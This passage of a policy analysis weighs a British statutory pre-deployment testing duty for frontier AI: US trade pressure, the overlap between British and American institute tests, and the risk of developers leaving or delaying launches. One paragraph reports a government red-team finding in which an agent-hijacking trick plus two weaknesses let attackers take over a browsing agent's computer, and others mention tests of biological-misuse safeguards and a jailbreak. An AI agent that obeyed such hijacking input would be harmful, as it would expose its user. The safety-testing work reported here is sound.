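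The Institute would most likely have received Mythos 5.1 only when the US government agreed, perhaps a few weeks earlier than otherwise. Anthropic might also have delayed the public version, Fable 5.1, in Britain while the two governments argued.

The law would have made a much bigger difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, when Google was under no known pressure from the US government. Google has a very large British business, so it would have had strong reason to comply.

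### Trade pressure

Washington could also retaliate against Britain instead of restricting the developer. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries that tax, fine or regulate American technology companies in ways he considered unfair. That June, Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after he broke off trade talks over it. Britain has a lot to lose because it sells roughly £200 billion of goods and services to the United States each year.

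The US government has already put pressure on Britain over technology. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then America's director of national intelligence, said that Britain had agreed to withdraw its demand for access to Apple users' encrypted data. The following month the two countries signed a technology agreement that included cooperation and staff exchanges between their AI institutes. The US suspended it in December over wider trade disagreements. Disputes unrelated to AI can therefore disrupt cooperation on testing.

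Retaliation can also target individuals. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of censoring Americans, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. According to Preston Byrne, two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would let Americans sue foreign "censors" in American courts by removing their immunity as arms of a state. A demand to test a model isn't censorship in any ordinary sense, but developers might argue that a model's answers are speech, and an order blocking a release would strengthen that argument.

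Still, threats don't always work. Britain kept its digital services tax in its May 2025 trade deal with Trump, and Ofcom has continued to enforce the Online Safety Act. The White House also dropped its objection to British testing in October 2026, after private lobbying.

A modest testing duty would be easier to defend than most of the rules Trump has attacked. It wouldn't raise money or restrict what Americans say, and it could apply equally to Google DeepMind in London, Anthropic in San Francisco and DeepSeek in China. Ministers would find it harder to defend fines of 10% of worldwide revenue, or a power to stop an American launch. It would be prudent to negotiate the exemption for British testers before passing the Act, because Washington would have less reason to grant it during a dispute.

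### Do the two institutes run the same tests?

American developers can reasonably ask why they should take similar tests twice. The British and American institutes both test whether models can hack or help with biological and chemical weapons, and both try to break models' safeguards. The overlap is clearest in cyber tests, since the White House's August framework is also about hacking.

Their missions differ, though. The British institute also studies loss of control and how models affect their users. When the Commerce Department renamed the American centre CAISI in June 2025, it told the centre to assess foreign rivals' AI and the danger of foreign influence. It also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI's study of DeepSeek later that year measured how often the company's models repeated the Chinese government's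 claims. That was sensible for American officials to measure, but it wouldn't be a high priority for Britain.

In 2024, the British and American institutes each ran their own tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same broad areas, and they shared their findings with Anthropic before the model's release. For hacking, the American team used 40 publicly available challenges, while the British team also used private ones that it had developed. This involves some duplication, but it is useful because a model may have seen answers to public challenges during training, and private ones provide a check on the result.

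The two institutes divided the work more clearly at OpenAI in 2025. CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser for its user, and found two new weaknesses. An attacker who combined them with a trick to hijack the agent could take over the computer it was using and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one working day. Meanwhile, the British institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and found the flaws in GPT-5. If OpenAI had worked with only one of the institutes, it could have missed the other's findings.

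In July 2026 CAISI and the British institute tested Kimi K3 together and produced a joint result within a week, so cooperation can save time. But Burke puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. If Britain stopped testing to avoid duplication, it would leave the work to a much smaller team.

### Accepting each other's results

Mutual recognition would let the Institute accept an American test result instead of repeating the test. Britain and the United States already do this for inspections of medicine factories. The American regulator can generally rely on a British inspection of a British factory, and vice versa. Each country still decides for itself which medicines to approve and can inspect a factory itself if it has doubts.

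For AI, the developer could give both institutes the same version of a model on the same day. The institutes would divide the tests between them, run them at the same time and exchange full records. The UK Institute might accept CAISI's results on standard hacking tasks and spend its time on biological safeguards and loss of control. It would repeat any test whose result looked odd, along with a small random sample of the rest.

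A British Act would need to say when the Institute could accept foreign test results. The tests should have covered the same versions of the model that the Institute would have asked for, and the Institute should be able to read the methods and complete records, not just a certificate saying that the model had passed.

Washington's preference for going first would delay developers more than the overlap between American and British tests. If American officials took their full 30 days and Britain's 20 working days began only afterwards, a developer would wait about 58 days, compared with about 30 if the tests ran at the same time.

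Britain can't fully recognise American test results at the moment, because the White House hasn't published the framework's measures. American officials could share the measures privately with the Institute, since the two governments exchange much more sensitive intelligence every day. But MPs and British companies would then have to trust a test they couldn't examine.

### When Britain needs its own answer

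The case for an independent British judgement has become stronger in 2026. CAISI published the Kimi K3 results on 23 July, but by August members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing reports. In April the US government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In November the centre still had no permanent head, and two former officials told Burke that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

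Critics worry that officials could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Burke also quotes the hope that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could turn out to be true. Nobody has shown that the White House has changed a test result, and CAISI's scientists may be doing excellent work in private, but Britain can't tell from outside.

American officials also have interests that Britain doesn't share. They may want to keep a model that is good at hacking to themselves for a while, or help an American company beat a Chinese one. In the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was, and both had an interest in the outcome. British hospitals and banks that had just lost access to the models would have benefited from an independent assessment.

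Britain doesn't need to repeat every American test, but it should be able to run any test itself when the result matters to British security, and to publish that result without asking Washington. It therefore needs its own access to the models. An Act could compel a reluctant company to provide that access, but Britain would need an agreement with Washington to keep the American government from blocking it.

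## Would binding duties drive developers away from Britain?

A short, predictable testing duty probably wouldn't drive the largest AI developers out of Britain. They are expanding in London, they have stayed in places with new AI laws, and they would lose far more by giving up their British customers than by making them wait a few weeks. The more realistic danger is that some models would reach Britain late. The danger would be much greater if Parliament made developers delay a launch worldwide until the Institute had finished its tests.

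### What leaving would mean

According to Constantin, Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that having rules and nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. He warned that Britain could lose access to frontier models, but he didn't distinguish between several things a developer might do, which would have very different consequences.

| What a developer might do | What Britain would lose | Would it get the developer out of a duty based on British sales? |
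|---|---|---|
| Move research staff abroad | Skilled jobs, tax and expertise | No |
| Cancel a data centre or other investment | Construction, computing capacity and some jobs | No |
| Release models in Britain late or never | New tools for businesses, the public and cyberdefenders | Only if it never released them |
| Stop cooperating voluntarily with the Institute | Early drafts, candid advice and tests beyond the legal minimum | No |

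Parliament could remove most of the incentive to relocate by basing the duty on sales. Google would then have to submit its next model for testing before selling it in Britain, even if it moved every DeepMind researcher to Zurich. Moving staff would help a developer only if the duty depended on where it did its research, as the offences in ControlAI's draft bill do.

A developer that stopped cooperating voluntarily would be harder to deal with, because it could do only what the law required. Ministers have said that the present arrangement works. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that on 8 July Narayan told Parliament that the Institute was getting early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without showing it to the Institute, which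 suggests that this access is not secure. If it were, a law would put valuable access at risk for little gain.

Fear of losing developers has already helped stop one bill. According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, the bill that ministers were preparing in early 2025 would have required companies to give the Institute their models for testing. Ministers repeatedly postponed it because they feared a backlash from the new American administration. At about the same time, Peter Mandelson, then ambassador to Washington, was drafting proposals to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment.

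### What delayed releases in the past?

The best evidence on late releases comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Researchers checked whether each model reached Britain and the EU later than the United States, or never, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

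Over eight years, the companies delayed or withheld 7% of the releases in Britain (about 26) and 11% in the EU (about 41). GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets to regulation. Nine had other main causes, including shortages of computing power and products that didn't yet support the right languages.

Britain had no frontier AI law during those eight years, so a testing duty can't have caused any of the British delays. GovAI thinks the main legal cause was data protection, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Figueiredo (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. In June 2024, for example, Meta paused its plans to train AI on British users' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the data protection regulator raised concerns, then restarted them that September.

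Very similar laws can also have different effects. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but didn't launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked the company about privacy. Britain and the EU had almost the same data protection law, but GovAI says that EU regulators enforced it more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models.

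Elle Smith used the 7% figure in October to argue against the government's AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. "Regulatory friction is already delaying British access to frontier models," Smith wrote. The word "already" is misleading, because GovAI found that delays had become less common and that none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in Britain in the first five months of 2026. Britain also never had to wait for whichever model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Meta raised the average by delaying or withholding about 15% of its releases in Britain.

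The study counts a minor update and a major new model equally. It also relies partly on companies' public explanations, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a late product. GovAI hasn't put the paper through formal peer review.

Still, the study supports a milder version of the objection, that laws sometimes delay models. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, wants policymakers to consider delays when they design AI rules. That seems right, but data protection law creates an unusually difficult kind of delay. If a company may have trained a model on data it had no right to use, it can't easily fix the problem before launch, and it may not know for months whether a regulator will object. Under a testing duty, the developer would hand over a finished model and wait a fixed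 number of days, which is much easier to plan for.

### What companies did after similar laws

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and GovAI found no strong evidence that they had delayed any release. But GovAI's data end before August 2026, when the European Commission could first enforce the duties, so the study can't show how developers behave when they can be fined.

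Companies' investment decisions provide some more recent evidence. Anthropic announced offices in Paris and Munich in November 2025, three months after the duties began. In October 2026 it was reportedly planning a consultancy with the private equity firm Hg, with hubs in London and Berlin (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*). Six weeks earlier, the Commission's spokesman had talked about recalling AI models. A company that expected to withdraw its models from the EU would be unlikely to plan a Berlin hub then.

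California's frontier law took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all still have their headquarters in the state. In 2024 OpenAI warned that an earlier, tougher Californian bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs away. The governor vetoed that bill, so nobody knows whether OpenAI was right. The law that did pass mostly requires documents and incident reports, which are unlikely to make a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars move.

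The Online Safety Act has driven some services away, mostly ones that earn little in Britain. Several small forums closed or blocked British visitors because their volunteers didn't want the legal risk. Pornhub introduced age checks in 2025, then closed its site to new British users in February 2026. Facebook, TikTok and YouTube stayed. WhatsApp and Signal said in 2023 that they would rather leave than weaken their encryption, but they stayed after ministers indicated that the government wouldn't use the relevant power until suitable technology existed.

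OpenAI has made a similar threat over AI law. In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

Companies do sometimes carry out threats to withdraw a service, however. In August 2023 Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under a new law. News was a small part of what people used its services for, so Meta could remove it without losing much. A testing duty would apply to a frontier developer's main product, so the developer couldn't escape it by removing a minor feature.

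Ritchie and colleagues warn that Britain's limited market could leave it open to "regulatory flight", and that developers are more likely to adopt EU rules worldwide than British ones. Their reasoning comes from *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), which argued that once a company has built a product to meet EU rules, selling the same version elsewhere is sometimes more profitable than making another. Britain is less able to make companies redesign their products, but a testing duty wouldn't require a different model for Britain unless the tests found something the developer ought to fix.

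### Offices and data centres

American AI companies have been expanding in London. AI firms signed for 565,000 square feet of office space there in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025 and 130,000 in 2024 (Constantin, 2026, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*). Anthropic took space for 800 people, about four times the number it then employed in the city. OpenAI opened its first permanent British office, and Google was moving teams into a new 11-storey building in King's Cross.

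The companies came mainly for the skilled workforce; a property developer quoted in the article said, "It's all about talent." They are less likely to leave suddenly because experienced researchers have homes, partners and children at school, and a nearby rival would hire anyone who didn't want to move. But the companies signed these leases when Britain had no testing law, so the leases can't show how the companies would react to one. Labour had promised binding rules in 2024, but by 2026 an AI developer could reasonably have stopped expecting them.

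Data centres are different, because a company can put them wherever power is cheap. In September 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a computing project in north-east England, with the chip company Nvidia and the British data centre firm Nscale. OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it would proceed "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment.

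That statement is the closest a developer has come to publicly blaming British regulation for a cancelled investment, but none of the reported reasons involved testing. The regulation concerned copyright, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK as energy costs and copyright rules block the path* (2026). Britain hadn't settled whether developers could train models on copyrighted work without permission. OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before selling shares to the public, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* suggests that wider uncertainties may have driven the decision.

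The pause was still a loss, because OpenAI had planned to install 8,000 specialised chips, and perhaps 31,000 eventually. But TechRadar's headline, *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs*, makes the loss look much bigger than it was. The article describes the £31 billion as wider technology investment across the country, separate from the data centre.

Reports of new investment need the same care. Koopman (2026) reported in *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback* that Nscale was in talks with Anthropic in October 2026 about a second computing deal worth $45 billion. The deal would benefit Nscale, a British company, but Nscale also builds data centres abroad, so the computers might not be in Britain.

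Not knowing what the law will be can also put investors off. In City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*, a critic of the 2025 postponement said that the EU had given businesses certainty, while British uncertainty "can drag on innovation and investment". In February 2026, before the government added the AI clause, the trade body techUK's *Briefing on the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* supported the Bill's aim but objected that the text "leaves substantial detail to secondary legislation and guidance". A testing Act would also leave a lot to regulations, so it could cause the same uncertainty.

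### What would a four-week wait cost?

The tests themselves would be cheap for a large developer. Suppose it assigns ten engineers, each costing $1 million a year, to help the Institute for four weeks, and the Institute makes 1,000 test attempts that each use 100 million tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the computing would cost $1 million and the engineers about $770,000, for a total of about $1.77 million. A developer with annual revenue of $68 billion, a twentieth of it from Britain, would earn that total from British customers in less than five hours.

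Waiting would cost much more. The estimates below use the same imaginary developer, with British revenue of $3.4 billion a year. Britain produces a little over 3% of the world's output, but the estimates assume it has a higher share of AI spending because it is a rich, English-speaking country. They also assume that the developer launches four major models a year, keeps selling the old model while the new one is delayed, and would increase its sales by 10% or 25% with each new model.

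| Wait at each launch | Extra sales from a new model | Yearly cost if only Britain waits | Yearly cost if the whole world waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10% | $26 million | $523 million |
| 4 weeks | 10% | $105 million | $2.1 billion |
| 4 weeks | 25% | $262 million | $5.2 billion |

If the duty delays only the British launch, the developer loses about 1% to 8% of its British sales. It would lose all of them by leaving Britain, so it should stay. If the duty delays every launch worldwide by four weeks, the yearly cost could exceed everything the developer earns in Britain, and leaving could make commercial sense.

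These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. They leave out customers who switch to a rival during the wait and never come back, although rivals covered by the same duty would have to wait in Britain too. They also count the whole standstill as extra delay, but a developer that sent the Institute a near-final version while finishing its own safety tests might lose only a few days, or none.

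The law should therefore let developers launch abroad while British testing continues, at least for models they run on their own servers. Criminals abroad could then use a new model before the Institute had finished testing it, and the exception wouldn't work for open-weight models. A developer of open-weight models that earned little in Britain would have the strongest reason to ignore the duty or withdraw.

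British customers could lose more from a delay than the developer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites OECD estimates that imply AI could add up to £38 billion of output each year, making the economy as much as £400 billion larger after ten years. If those gains always came four weeks late, Britain would lose about £2.9 billion a year. That is an extreme upper limit, because most organisations take much longer than four weeks to start using a new model. If a tenth of the gain depended on having the newest model immediately, the loss would be about £290 million a year.

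Delayed access to new models would be most worrying in cyberdefence. Smith points out that someone recently used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. If attackers abroad had a new model for a month before British defenders did, a law meant to improve security could make it worse. Parliament could avoid most of this risk by letting vetted defenders, such as the National Cyber Security Centre and large hospitals' security teams, use a model during the standstill.

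The business committee thinks regulation could also bring economic benefits, because people won't adopt AI they don't trust. The Tony Blair Institute similarly argues that well-designed rules can speed up adoption. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, which have to justify their choice of software to regulators, but the benefit is much harder to measure than a delay.

### Developers who ask for testing

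The claim that testing laws would drive developers away looks weaker now that some developers are asking for such laws. Anthropic supported California's frontier law before it passed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

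A standstill of 20 working days is less than half the wait Amodei suggests. Anthropic would find it awkward to call that intolerable in Britain, though it could reasonably object to repeating similar tests for every government that asked.

Companies also change their minds about regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Ministers shouldn't rely on any company's support lasting until a bill becomes law.

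David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December 2026. The charge is that established companies welcome rules that they can afford and their challengers can't. It has some merit. A full test might cost $1.8 million in staff and computing, which is trivial for Anthropic but would be 9% of annual revenue for a company earning $20 million. Established laboratories also already know the Institute's staff and have years of practice preparing models for them.

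But who would bear the cost matters more than Amodei's motives. Well-funded challengers have the best grounds for complaint, because they would have to pay for the tests before they had much revenue. The Institute could help by paying for the computing the tests require and giving every newcomer the same technical advice.

Waiting may hurt the leading company more than its challengers, because a four-week delay to the best model gives rivals four more weeks to catch up. Incumbents would gain much more from expensive licences, or from rules that only a very large compliance department could follow, than from a short, state-funded test.

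### Smaller British firms

A start-up in Leeds that sells software for finding bugs probably builds its product on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. The start-up would never have to submit anything to the Institute. But if its American competitors got the newest model four weeks earlier, they could release a better product first. That delay could hurt a young company trying to win its first large customer more than any legal fee.

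The duty itself therefore matters less to most British AI firms than its effect on developers' launch dates. Parliament could let developers give British firms test versions during the standstill, provided the firms didn't use them to serve the public. The firms could then finish their own products and launch them the day the standstill ended.

Constantin writes in an article on London that American expansion is already squeezing British start-ups by bidding up the pay of people they want to hire. If a testing law persuaded a large laboratory to shrink its London office, some start-ups would find hiring easier. But they would probably lose more in the long run, because people who learn their trade at a large laboratory often leave to found companies nearby. Former DeepMind staff have started several such companies.

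Some British firms would gain business from a testing duty. The business committee thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the work of checking AI systems for other people. But if the Institute did all the compulsory tests itself, free of charge, British testing companies could lose their most obvious customers.
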